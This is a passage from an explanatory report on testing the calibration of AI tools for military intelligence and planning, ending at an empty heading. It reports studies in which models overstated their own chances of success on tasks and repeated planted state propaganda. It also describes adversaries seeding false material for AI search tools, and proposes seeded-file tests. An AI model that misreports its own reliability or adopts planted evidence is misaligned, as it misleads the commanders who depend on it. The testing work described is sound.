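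Higher probability, less disagreement and lower responsiveness (a lower chance that more work would change the estimate) all significantly increased support for acting. The effect of more reliable evidence narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), although reliability did affect other answers. Responsiveness mattered most when participants considered waiting. If more work could change the estimate, average support for delay was above 5 on a seven-point scale whether or not the analysts disagreed. If more work was unlikely to change it, average support was 5.01 when the analysts disagreed and 4.31 when they mostly agreed.

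In a second experiment, 1,000 online participants made political forecasts and rated each one on all three parts. They gave the three parts the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns across questions. Untrained people can therefore tell the parts apart, at least when asked about each one separately. These were short surveys, and Friedman and Zeckhauser knew of no real case of officials discussing all three. The results still suggest that a tool that writes only "moderate confidence" leaves out information that would affect a commander's decision to wait.

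### Grading sources and reports

NATO's intelligence doctrine uses a grading system that British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. The system grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. The letters run from A, for a completely reliable source, down to E, for an unreliable one. Sources with a B can usually be relied on, and those with a D usually can't. The numbers run from 1, for completely credible information, down to 5, for information that is improbable.

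The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number largely on whether independent sources confirm the report. F and 6 mean that the source or report can't be judged, not that it is the worst. A new informant gets an F for lack of a record, so a model is wrong to rank every F source below every E source.

Graders are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, but often don't. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. A 1978 study by Miron and colleagues suggests that graders use the source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility, but not the reverse.

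Readers of the grades have a similar problem. In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British analysts judged reports by their grades alone. They rated A5 information as more trustworthy than E1 information, even though a 5 means the information is improbable. When asked how likely the information was to be accurate, they rated E1 higher. The word "trustworthy" apparently made them think of the source.

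To test whether a model confuses the two grades, the tester can keep the description of a source's record the same and change only whether other reports confirm its claim. The model should then change only the number. If the tester instead changes only the record, the model should change only the letter.

### What a model means by "confidence"

In machine-learning papers, as in the calibration measures, "confidence" means the probability that an answer is correct, so a forecast that a fair coin will land heads has 50 percent confidence. An intelligence analyst would have high analytic confidence in that 50 percent estimate. Reports of well-calibrated confidence in these papers therefore usually provide no evidence about analytic confidence.

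The same ambiguity affects prompts. If an analyst asks "How confident are you that the faction will attack?", a model could reasonably answer "50 percent", meaning the likelihood. It could also answer "low", because the evidence is thin, or "fairly confident", because the informant has been right before. A tester who scores all these replies as probabilities will get a meaningless result. Three separate questions avoid this:

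1. What is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that the faction will attack by Friday?
2. How much could another week of collection change that probability?
3. From A to F, how reliable is this source's record, whether or not this report is true?

The second question covers only responsiveness. If the tool reports analytic confidence as a single level, the tester should also ask how much the estimate depends on background assumptions and how much informed analysts might disagree.

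### Changing one thing at a time

The clearest test of whether a model separates likelihood, analytic confidence and source reliability is to change one feature of a file and see which answers change. The usual ten runs of each version will show whether a difference is larger than the normal variation between runs.

| Change to the file | Likelihood | Analytic confidence | Source grade |
|---|---|---|---|
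| A D source makes the claim instead of a B source | moves towards what the other evidence supports | falls if the judgment depends on this report | falls |
| 20 of 40 past convoys used the north road, instead of 1 of 2 | stays at 50 percent | rises | stays the same |
| A satellite pass tomorrow should settle the question | stays the same | falls, because the estimate may soon change | stays the same |
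| A second document repeats the first report | stays the same | stays the same | stays the same |

Suppose the other evidence gives a 30 percent chance that a brigade has received its bridging equipment, and then a source says that it has. If the source would say so in 90 percent of cases where it was true and 10 percent where it was false, the probability rises to 79 percent. With a weaker source, whose rates are 60 and 40 percent, it rises only to 39 percent. NATO's reliability letters don't come with such rates, so the tester can predict the size of the change only if the file gives the source's record in numbers.

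Recent models respond to how a source presents itself, sometimes for bad reasons. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate. They measured one source's influence as

$$\frac{\text{model's estimate}-\text{average of the others}}{\text{source's figure}-\text{average of the others}},$$

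which is 0 if the model ignores the source and 1 if it adopts the source's figure. In one case, the other sources averaged about 82 percent and a lone analyst said 49, with an impossibly narrow margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious but still settled on 52 to 55 percent, an influence of roughly 0.86.

Describing a plausible method greatly increased a lone source's influence. Adding valid statistics increased it further, and adding impossible ones produced about 74 percent of that further increase. Yet the models nearly always spotted the flaw in the retention claim when they reviewed it by itself. Prompts to check the statistics had mixed results, although Pradhan and Goley conclude that the prompts produced only blanket scepticism. For GPT-5.4, a checklist naming the exact flaws cut the influence of impossible statistics by 0.22 and of valid ones by only 0.04. The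 checklist isn't a practical remedy because writing it requires knowing the flaws in advance. The tests covered business and public health, so a defence tester would have to repeat the comparison with graded intelligence reports.

**More evidence with the same balance.** The convoy question works because it concerns a rate. If the analyst starts with no view about how often convoys use the north road, and $k$ of $n$ have done so, the chance that the next one will is

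$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

Whether one of two convoys took the north road or 20 of 40 did, the estimated chance that the next one will is 50 percent. After one more convoy takes the north road, the first estimate rises to 60 percent and the second only to 51. Conflicting reports about a single fact would not illustrate this difference as well, because ten equally reliable, independent reports on each side cancel out just as one on each side does, and the next report should then move the estimate by the same amount in both cases.

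Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, ran this kind of test with coin tosses on nine open models. They measured how much weight each model gave to earlier tosses relative to new ones. For 64 earlier tosses, the correct weight is 64. The models' weights ranged from 20 to 53 when they saw the full record and from 9 to 151 when they saw only the totals. Larger models did no better. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, the weights were 58 to 67 for both forms of evidence, but the answers followed the written counts even when those counts were wrong. A military tool may therefore treat a log of sightings very differently from an accurate summary of it, so testers should try both.

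Suppose an estimate stands at 50 percent, and a promised satellite image is equally likely to move it to 95 or to 5 percent. The average of those two outcomes is still 50, so knowing that the image is coming gives no reason by itself to change the estimate. This assumes the satellite pass is routine. If a commander ordered it because of a new suspicion, the order itself would be evidence.

A test of how a model treats a repeated report must use an obvious copy as the second document, because an independent report would be real confirmation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals or social media, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. In intelligence work, several reports may trace back to one informant, and the same weakness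 would make that person's claim look corroborated.

A model that passes these tests responds to the right features but may still respond to them too much or too little. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark that covers source reliability and the independence of evidence, also cautions against treating sensitivity to these cues as a measure of factual correctness.

### Scoring analytic confidence

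No single outcome can show whether "low confidence" was justified, because the phrase doesn't describe how likely the event was. It implies that new evidence could change the estimate, which a tester can check. The model reads an archived file, gives a probability and a confidence level, then reads the next week's reports and gives a new probability. Low-confidence estimates should change more on average than high-confidence ones.

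Suppose that, after new reporting, a model's probability estimates move by an average of 18 points where it had stated "low" confidence, 11 where it had stated "moderate" and 4 where it had stated "high". The confidence levels are then informative. If the estimates move by about 10 points at all three levels, the levels are uninformative. With 50 estimates at each level, and changes that typically vary by 15 points, a difference of less than about six points between two levels could easily be chance. The tester should compare estimates that start at similar probabilities, since one that starts at 95 percent usually has less room to move. Some weeks also bring much more news than others, so it helps to do a separate run that adds an invented report of the same strength to every file.

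Movement alone doesn't show good judgment. A stubborn model that never changes its mind would justify every "high confidence" label, and an erratic one would justify every "low". The outcomes can expose both. If a model's first estimates $p_1$ and second estimates $p_2$ both make correct use of the evidence, then on average

$$(p_2-p_1)^2 = \text{Brier}_1-\text{Brier}_2.$$

If a model revises estimates of 50 percent to 70 or 30 percent and the new estimates are calibrated, the average squared change is 0.04 and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.21. If the score improves by much less than the average squared change, the model's revisions are too large or random. If it improves by more, they are probably too small.

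This method scores responsiveness, which can differ from the other two parts of confidence, the reliability of the evidence and the range of opinion. A forecast of war by 2030 may rest on thin evidence and divide experts, yet barely change after another month of study. To test the reliability of the evidence, the tester can change a background assumption, such as how often similar factions have attacked, while keeping the reports the same. If the estimate swings from 30 to 70 percent, it rests mostly on that assumption, so the model should not describe its evidence as strong. To measure the range of opinion, several analysts can independently estimate the probability from the same file. The model should predict more disagreement on the files where their answers differ most.

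## Measuring the confidence implied by plans and running estimates

A tester has to measure a military plan's implied confidence, which is the certainty that officers take from reading it. A plan rarely contains a likelihood term, a confidence level or a source grade, so the tests for those don't apply.

### How staffs build plans and keep estimates

A course of action begins as a sketch and a short narrative of which units will do what. Planners refine it and screen it against five criteria. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* defines a course of action as suitable if it accomplishes the task and its purpose, feasible if the time, space and resources allow it, and acceptable if it is worth the cost. It must also be distinguishable from the other candidates and complete, meaning it covers all the tasks.

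Each criterion gets a yes or a no, so a plan with a 60 percent chance of finishing on time and one with a 95 percent chance can both pass as feasible.

The staff then plays each plan against the enemy's likely reactions in a wargame and compares the plans that remain, often in a table of scores called a decision matrix. The commander chooses the criteria, and Marine Corps University's *COA War Game* lists options such as speed, limits on casualties and ease of supply. Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects language models to help at nearly every step, including drafting the plans, simulating the enemy and building the matrix.

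A running estimate continues throughout an operation. Small Wars Journal's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (2025), which reprints a US Army lessons-learned paper, describes its purpose as judging whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the staff can support the next operation. Each staff section lists facts, assumptions, the state of friendly and enemy forces, and civil considerations, followed by conclusions and recommendations with their risks. The section should revise its estimate whenever new reports affect it. According to The Company Leader's *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022), many staffs instead set the estimate aside after their first analysis of the mission.

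### Where certainty enters without a probability

Planners make assumptions where they lack facts, and a subordinate headquarters then treats its superior's assumptions as facts. A division may assume that a bridge will carry tanks, and its brigade may then write "The bridge will carry tanks" although nobody has inspected it. A model can also state the assumption as a fact when it summarizes the division's order.

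Timings cause a similar problem. "Engineers will clear the mines by 0700" sounds firm, but if 0700 is the engineers' own median estimate, they have only an even chance of finishing by then. Omissions are harder to notice. If a plan never mentions the enemy's reserve, a reader may assume the reserve will stay where it is.

A ranking of plans usually has no margin of error. Planners might compare two plans on each criterion, give 1 to the better and 2 to the worse, and choose the plan with the lower total. If plan A is faster and plan B is better on casualties and supply, B wins by 4 to 5. If speed is given triple weight, A wins by 7 to 8. Plan A also gets a 1 for speed whether it saves ten minutes or ten hours. The weighting itself is easy to get wrong, and a 2016 change to the U.S. Army's *FM 6-0 Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) corrected errors in its instructions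 for weighting.

An estimate can become less reliable as it ages, even if its wording stays the same. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance at 0600 that the enemy's reserve is at a depot, and that if it is there, it has a 10 percent chance of leaving for good in each following hour. By noon, the chance that it is still there is $0.9^7$, or 48 percent. A staff that updates its estimates only once or twice a day, a routine that the paper in Small Wars Journal criticizes, would still be showing the 0600 estimate.

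The same paper advises staffs to brief their conclusions first and keep the supporting facts ready in case the commander asks. It compares the facts to the numbers 2, 4 and 3 and the conclusion to their sum, 9. This is sensible when the commander is busy, but if each number could be off by one, the sum could be anything from 6 to 12. A tool that drafts such estimates should give such a range along with its conclusion.

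### Scoring a five-sentence plan

This invented plan contains each of these problems:

> The bridge at Dorn will carry the brigade's tanks. The lead battalion will cross by 0500. Engineers will clear the mines beyond the bridge by 0700. The high ground on the far bank is unoccupied. This is the best of the three courses of action.

The tester first breaks the text into claims that can turn out true or false, and gives each one a deadline and a source for checking it. A second person should check the list before anyone knows the outcomes. To catch omissions, the tester also goes through a fixed checklist of enemy reactions, weather, supply and communications, which here adds a claim about the enemy's reserve.

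Next, about ten officers like those who would use the tool read the plan without seeing the evidence behind it. For each claim, they give the probability that the plan conveys, which may differ from their own. The tester takes the median and records how much the readers disagree. In a separate conversation, the tester gives the model the original evidence and asks it how probable each claim is.

| Claim | How certainty entered | Readers | Model | Result in an exercise |
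|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge carries the tanks | assumption written as fact | 95% | 90% | true |
| The battalion crosses by 0500 | single timing | 90% | 75% | true |
| Engineers clear the mines by 0700 | single timing | 90% | 60% | false |
| The high ground is unoccupied at 0500 | yesterday's estimate | 90% | 80% | true |
| The enemy's reserve does not reach Dorn by 0900 | left out of the plan | 85% | 55% | false |

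The readers' figures average 90 percent and the model's average 72 percent, while 60 percent of the claims came true. The plan's implied confidence was 30 points too high, and the model's stated confidence was 12 points too high. The Brier scores are 0.31 for the readers' figures and 0.16 for the model's. Five claims from one plan are too few to show much, especially since one delay can cause another. A real test needs dozens of plans and a margin of error based on the number of plans.

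The 18-point gap between the readers' estimate and the model's is a drafting fault, because the text implied more confidence than the model's own estimate. The developer could correct much of it by having the tool print a probability beside each step. The remaining 12 points would be a fault in the model's judgment if they persisted across many plans, and better wording would not remove them.

The plan's last sentence, which calls this course of action "the best," needs a different test. The tester can have the model repeat the comparison ten times from the same evidence. If it ranks this course first only six times, "the best" conveys more certainty than the model's answers support.

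### From single steps to the whole plan

A plan can fail even when every step looks safe. If five independent steps each have a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

The readers' five figures in the table also multiply to 59 percent. Five independent steps would each need about a 98 percent chance of success for the whole plan to have a 90 percent chance.

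Multiplying is correct only if the steps are independent, or if each figure is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Without that information, the tester can still set limits on the chance $P$ that every step succeeds:

$$1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\;\le\; P \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

If each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of success, the whole plan therefore has a chance between 50 and 90 percent. The upper limit can be used to check a model's estimates for consistency without knowing the outcomes. In the example, the model estimated 55 percent for the least likely step, so a higher estimate for the whole plan would be inconsistent. If the steps were independent, the model's estimates would give the plan only an 18 percent chance.

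Some plans can succeed even if a step fails. If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, and it still works if any one of them fails but not if two do, its chance of success is about 92 percent. Planners should therefore mark which steps are essential before the tester combines the figures.

### Models' confidence in their own work

The best evidence on how models judge their chances during a long task comes from software. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models 499 programming problems and up to 70 actions for each. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The reasoning models did no better than the others,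 and some did worse.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which is reasonable, but it also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail. A tool that maintains a running estimate might do the same, so a tester should plot its confidence over time separately for claims that turned out true and claims that turned out false. If confidence rises on the false claims, it may reflect the amount of work done rather than the evidence.

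In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in turn, paying a dollar for correct code and charging a dollar for incorrect code. The models could solve only half of the tasks, but every model's predicted success rate stayed above 50%, even after it saw the results of earlier contracts. Several Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts, which greatly increased their profits. Showing a planning tool the results of its earlier plans may therefore help, but only with some models.

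The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers have since replaced. The models were also predicting their own success at writing code. A military plan's success depends on troops, weather and an enemy, so models' overconfidence about plans may be much larger or smaller.

The evidence conflicts on whether a model's words match its internal uncertainty. Barkan and colleagues found that the models they tested accepted contracts fairly consistently when their stated chance of success was above some threshold, which suggests the figure reflected something that guided their choices. But the prompt asked for the figure and then the decision in the same reply, so a model may have made a decision to fit the number it had just written. By contrast, the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often declined a bet after stating 90 percent confidence or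 more.

Both studies compared stated confidence figures with choices, but most plans contain neither a confidence figure nor a hedge. A tester can check whether a plan's wording is overconfident by having the model draft the same plan ten times from the same evidence. If each draft gives a single time for clearing the mines without qualification, but the times range from 0600 to 1000 across the drafts, the wording implies more certainty than the model's answers support.

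### Outcomes for plans that nobody carries out

Staffs draft several plans and commanders choose at most one, so most plans never have an outcome. Testers can still check some of a plan's claims, for example by having engineers inspect a bridge or a driver time a route. For the rest, they have to rely on expert judgment, simulation or exercises.

The US Air Force used expert screening in its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. Software teams built planning tools in about two weeks, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, tried them out. The published accounts don't name the companies or identify which tools used language models.

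The Air Force said that in the first experiment, in 2025, the tools made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, that July, the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude, who gave those figures, also said the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

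The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools were about as accurate as people in the same experiment. Both accounts can be true, because people's plans also contain errors. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and one software correction would have raised this above 90 percent.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) shows that the test conditions favoured the tools. The organizers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants'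 normal training and used unclassified approximations of the usual data. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted the briefing material so that its software could read it.

The 97 percent probably also overstates the tool's true rate, because it is the highest score among several tools. If seven tools all had a true rate of 90 percent and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 97 percent by chance. The simulation did not fully include weather, which organizers added by hand as events such as airfield closures, so the experiment may have been a weak test of the kind of sensor error that appeared in the second experiment.

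Even a fair viability score measures only accuracy, and the published accounts don't report how confident the tools appeared. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that battle managers in the second experiment received ranked lists, often with reasons that made them more confident in their decisions. If they took each recommendation from the tool that scored 70 percent as 95 percent likely to be valid, the tool's implied confidence was 25 points too high. One participant in the third experiment called some outputs "about 80% solutions", but this described the quality of the drafts, not a probability.

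Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If each step were right 97 percent of the time and errors were independent, all 13 would be right only 67 percent of the time. In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tool in one workflow. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that decisions became faster but gives no viability figure because data analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an official account of another DASH experiment, gives no viability or error rates either.

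A tester who uses expert screening should have at least two officers judge each plan separately, without knowing whether a person or a tool wrote it. Adding some plans with known faults shows how many faults the officers miss. The officers still judge only whether a plan could work, so their verdicts can't be used to score a model's estimate that a plan is 90 percent likely to succeed. The tester should instead ask the model how likely the officers are to call the plan viable.

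A simulation plays a plan through to a result. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had versions of GPT-4 plan an attack across a river in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The prompt told the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. Each plan was therefore supposed to come with an argument in its favour, but the template had no place for its probability of success.

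After a person commented on the plans, the best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert on average. The plans also led to more friendly casualties than the other methods, possibly because each unit received one order at the start, while the expert and the other programs could keep adjusting their orders. GPT-4 is now old, so the study is mainly useful as an example of how to test plans.

For each version, the researchers ran five plans ten times each. But they describe the game as mostly deterministic, so the ten runs of a plan largely repeated one result, and the 50 runs gave little more evidence than five runs, one per plan, would have. The enemy also followed a script, moving to fixed positions and firing at whatever came within range, so the simulation can't show whether a plan overlooked a clever enemy reaction. If the language model that wrote the plan also plays the enemy,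 it may overlook the same reaction again.

A simulator's results also depend on its assumptions. If its map includes a bridge at Dorn that is strong enough for tanks, the bridge will hold in every run, so the runs can't test whether it would. The tester should leave claims about such assumptions out of the score or vary the assumptions between runs.

**Exercises.** Sri Lanka Navy doctrine calls wargaming the most reliable basis, short of execution, for understanding and improving a plan. An exercise with troops and a live opponent can test more than a wargame on a map, because vehicles break down, messages arrive late and the opponent can act unexpectedly. But umpires decide who wins the fighting, safety rules limit what units may do, and repeating the exercise 50 times is impractical. Staffs also change the plan during the exercise, so a claim may fail only because the commander took another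 route. The tester should settle the list of claims when the exercise begins and void any that depend on an order the commander later withdrew.

Exercises can also show how far to trust the cheaper methods, officer review and simulation. If a staff plans to try out 20 plans in exercises, the tester can first run them in a simulator and have officers screen them. If the plans that pass do no better in the exercises than the ones that fail, a model's good score against the officers' judgments or the simulator's results would be poor evidence of how its plans would do in the field.

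## Testing when an adversary hides or plants evidence

An opponent can also change the evidence a model receives. Denial means withholding signs of what is happening, for example by moving bridging equipment only under cloud. Deception means supplying false signs, such as dummy vehicles or a double agent's reports. The two usually go together. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) describes the argument of Barton Whaley, who studied tricks in war and stage magic, that every deception has one part that hides the real and another that shows the false.

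Some deceptions confuse the target, and a well-calibrated model should respond by becoming less certain. Others make one wrong answer look convincing, which damages calibration more because it raises confidence while lowering accuracy.

*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) cites Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases where someone attempted it, and 79 percent of the cases exploited what the target already believed. Some warning signs got through in every case. The 91 percent may be too high, since failed deceptions probably leave less of a record.

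### Why a peacetime result stops holding

A calibration test shows how often a model's judgments are correct under ordinary conditions. In a conflict, the opponent controls some of the evidence the model sees, so judgments based on similar-looking files may be correct less often.

In the earlier example, an honest source reported that a brigade had received its bridging equipment. The source would make this report in 90 percent of cases where it was true and 10 percent of cases where it was false. The report was therefore nine times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, and it raised the probability of the claim from 30 to 79 percent.

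Now add a 30 percent chance that the opponent would plant this report whatever the truth. The report would then appear in $0.3+0.7\times0.9=0.93$ of the true cases and $0.3+0.7\times0.1=0.37$ of the false ones, which gives

$$\frac{0.3\times0.93}{0.3\times0.93+0.7\times0.37}\approx 0.52.$$

A model whose 79 percent estimate was perfectly calibrated in peacetime would now be overconfident by 27 points, even though the model has not changed.

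More reports don't solve the problem if the opponent may control all the channels. The table shows the correct probability when every available source reports that the equipment has arrived.

| Sources, all agreeing | All honest and independent | 30 percent chance that the opponent controls them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 52% |
| 2 | 97% | 55% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 54% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 44% |

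If each honest source misses real equipment one time in ten, ten of them will all report it only about 35 percent of the time, whereas a planted story appears in all ten every time. Perfect agreement therefore suggests that the opponent planted the story, and with enough agreeing sources the probability that the equipment is real falls back towards 30 percent. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the same effect in archaeological and legal evidence, where the hidden cause is a systemic failure instead of an enemy.

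People tend to make the opposite judgment. Heuer cites research in which people were more confident after seeing a small amount of consistent evidence than after seeing a larger amount with some contradictions.

Missing evidence needs the same treatment. If the source reports nothing, and the opponent is hiding nothing, the 30 percent chance falls to about 5 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that the brigade would conceal its equipment completely, silence would follow in 37 percent of the cases where the equipment was there, and the answer becomes

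$$\frac{0.3\times0.37}{0.3\times0.37+0.7\times0.9}\approx 0.15.$$

A lack of sightings is still reassuring, but the remaining risk is three times as high. This assumes that somebody looked. If cloud covered the depot all week, a lack of satellite sightings should not change the estimate.

*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) uses Bayes' rule to show that a weak report supporting a claim can lower the claim's probability when stronger evidence should have been easy to find. For example, if a column of bridging trucks had driven through a busy town, there should be photographs as well as one rumour.

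### What models do with misleading text

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models general-knowledge questions with a passage that contained the answer, then added two false passages that supported a wrong answer. Calibration error rose sharply, but average stated confidence hardly changed. When the added passages were irrelevant instead, confidence rose. A staff officer who sees "90 percent" from such a model therefore can't tell whether its sources agreed.

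Liu and colleagues improved calibration by training models to fall back on what they had already learned when passages conflicted. This is a poor rule for intelligence, though it may suit trivia. Training data can't show where a brigade is today, and the opponent may be exploiting the model's existing assumptions.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration worsened when none of ten retrieved passages was useful, but became very good when one was. Adding another ten useless passages made little difference. Unhelpful passages are a milder problem than a coordinated lie, but the result fits the old maxim, repeated by Heuer, that a deceiver should control as many channels as possible.

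State-linked material already reaches commercial chatbots through web search, and how often they repeat it depends heavily on the topic. In a test for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots answered 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than search engines did. But for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims that mainstream outlets had barely covered. Each model repeated the claims in about 70 percent of 128 answers.

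The two tests also use different counting rules. GDI includes answers that repeat a claim and then question it, and Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20 percent for Mistral. Coverage is still the most likely reason for most of the gap, since NPR's stories had all spread widely enough for fact-checkers to write about them. Military questions often resemble GDI's. One GDI question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Asked eight times, Mistral gave answers that ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified statement that the village had fallen.

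Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. When GDI excluded 191 of them from Claude's searches, they almost vanished from the results, but GDI found no clear change in how often Claude's answers agreed with the claims. The sample was only 34 matched answers.

*GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine, examines what happens when hostile states place false material where AI search tools will find it. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, about one in six of 3,000 responses from five models supported or amplified the claims of a sanctioned Russian outlet, 31 percent used the claims without mentioning their source, and 52 percent rebutted them. A smaller study of 13 prompts, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that only 5 percent of responses repeated disinformation, as UTS (2025) reports. The study attributes chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked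 sites to gaps in credible coverage and finds little evidence of deliberate manipulation. Whether anyone targeted the models matters for policy, but a false report damages a model's calibration just as much either way.

None of these chatbot studies collected probabilities, so they measure accuracy and wording, not calibration. Wording can still mislead readers. For example, Meta AI answered one of NPR's questions as though a false story were true and didn't express doubts until the sixth paragraph, which a busy reader might never reach.

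*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were also bad at detecting omitted information, and did worse when less was missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped substantially. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that review clinical notes, and points out that nobody can insert placeholders without already knowing where the gaps are. An intelligence staff often knows where they are, because it has a record of what its satellites and sources were looking for. It can give the model a list of the signs an attack should produce, each marked "seen", "looked for and not seen" or "not looked for".

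### The hidden piece in Regent Chess

A chess experiment from August 2026 comes closer to testing models against an opponent who hides something. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) used Regent Chess, a variant in which a player wins by capturing the enemy piece that secretly holds royal status. From its fourth turn, each side can transfer that status to another piece without telling the other side, and it can do so again 15 moves after each transfer. Every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal. The software recorded the correct answer, so Joshi could score every estimate.

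The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, captured 62 pieces that it had called at least 50 percent likely to be royal, and only one was. It was therefore overconfident on those captures by at least 48 percentage points. It was right on 0 of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in a second, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. Across all its captures in the first batch, its Brier score was about seven times as bad as if it had spread the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces.

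The other models did better, though on very few captures. GPT-5 mini was right on 2 of 14, Gemini 3 Flash on 7 of 24 with a short output limit and 4 of 10 with a longer one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4 of 8. Gemini 3.1 Pro could even be well calibrated if its stated probabilities were close to 50 percent.

The figure of 1 in 62 shouldn't be applied to intelligence work. Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated of the fifteen models in ConfidenceBench. Captures are also a skewed sample, because players tend to capture exposed pieces, which are less likely to be royal. Capturing the royal piece ends the game, so one game can supply many wrong captures but only one right one. None of the prediction methods Joshi tried, including a purpose-built tracking program, reliably beat an even spread of probability once the royal status could move. The model therefore couldn't have been expected to find the piece,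 but it was wrong to be so certain. The opponent was a fixed program that did not respond to the model's beliefs, so the game tested concealment but not attempts to mislead.

The test's design is more transferable than its numerical result. A tester can ask the model for a probability at every decision and separately score the probabilities that led to action. Looking only at whether the model won would miss errors in its estimates. In one game, Flash-Lite gave a piece no chance of being royal, captured it for ordinary tactical reasons and won.

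### A test with honest, thinned and seeded files

Few published tests include an opponent at all. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, calls the gap between benign and adversarial conditions the most critical validity failure in research on AI for cyber threat intelligence. A defence tester can close part of that gap by preparing three versions of each case:

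| Version | What the tester does | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | keeps the reports as they arrived | gives its normal estimate |
| Thinned | removes signs that an opponent could have hidden | treats silence as weaker evidence |
| Seeded | adds reports that an opponent could have planted | gives agreement between suspect sources less weight |

The versions have to match in everything else. Extra text can raise confidence by itself, so the honest file needs as many neutral reports as the seeded file has planted ones. The tester should also thin files where nothing was being hidden, or a model could infer from a thin file alone that something was. Some planted stories should be true, as they would be if the opponent told the same story whatever the plan. Otherwise, a model could score well by believing the opposite of any suspicious report.

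Each version goes to the model in a separate conversation, and each gets its own calibration score. With 200 cases, the margin of error on accuracy is at most about seven points per version. These invented results show three possible outcomes, with the share of correct answers first and average confidence second:

| Version | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 85%, 87% | 84%, 83% | 62%, 60% |
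| Thinned | 70%, 86% | 71%, 73% | 60%, 59% |
| Seeded | 52%, 88% | 58%, 62% | 57%, 58% |

Model A passes a peacetime test but is 36 points overconfident when an adversary plants reports. Model B does what is wanted, since its confidence falls about as much as its accuracy. Model C is the best calibrated of the three, but it discounts nearly every report, so it is barely better than chance even on files nobody has tampered with. On those files its Brier score would be about 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the other two, if each model were equally confident in all its answers.

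A smaller set of invented files can test whether a model adjusts its estimate by the right amount. If the file gives the rates from the brigade example, the model should answer about 79 percent. If the file adds a 30 percent chance that the opponent planted the report whatever the truth, the answer should fall to about 52 percent. If the opponent certainly planted it whatever the truth, the answer should return to 30 percent, the estimate before the report. A model that drops to 10 percent is treating a worthless report as evidence against the claim. Adding a photograph from the staff's own engineers, which the opponent could not have tampered with, tests whether the model still gives weight to reliable evidence.

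The tester can also check whether a report still affects the model's estimate after being discredited. Heuer describes experiments in which people's impressions persisted even after the experimenters told them the evidence was false. To test a model for this, the tester can let it read a file containing a report and give an estimate, then reveal that the report was worthless. The new estimate should match the one the model gives when the file never contained the report.

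### When suspicion misleads

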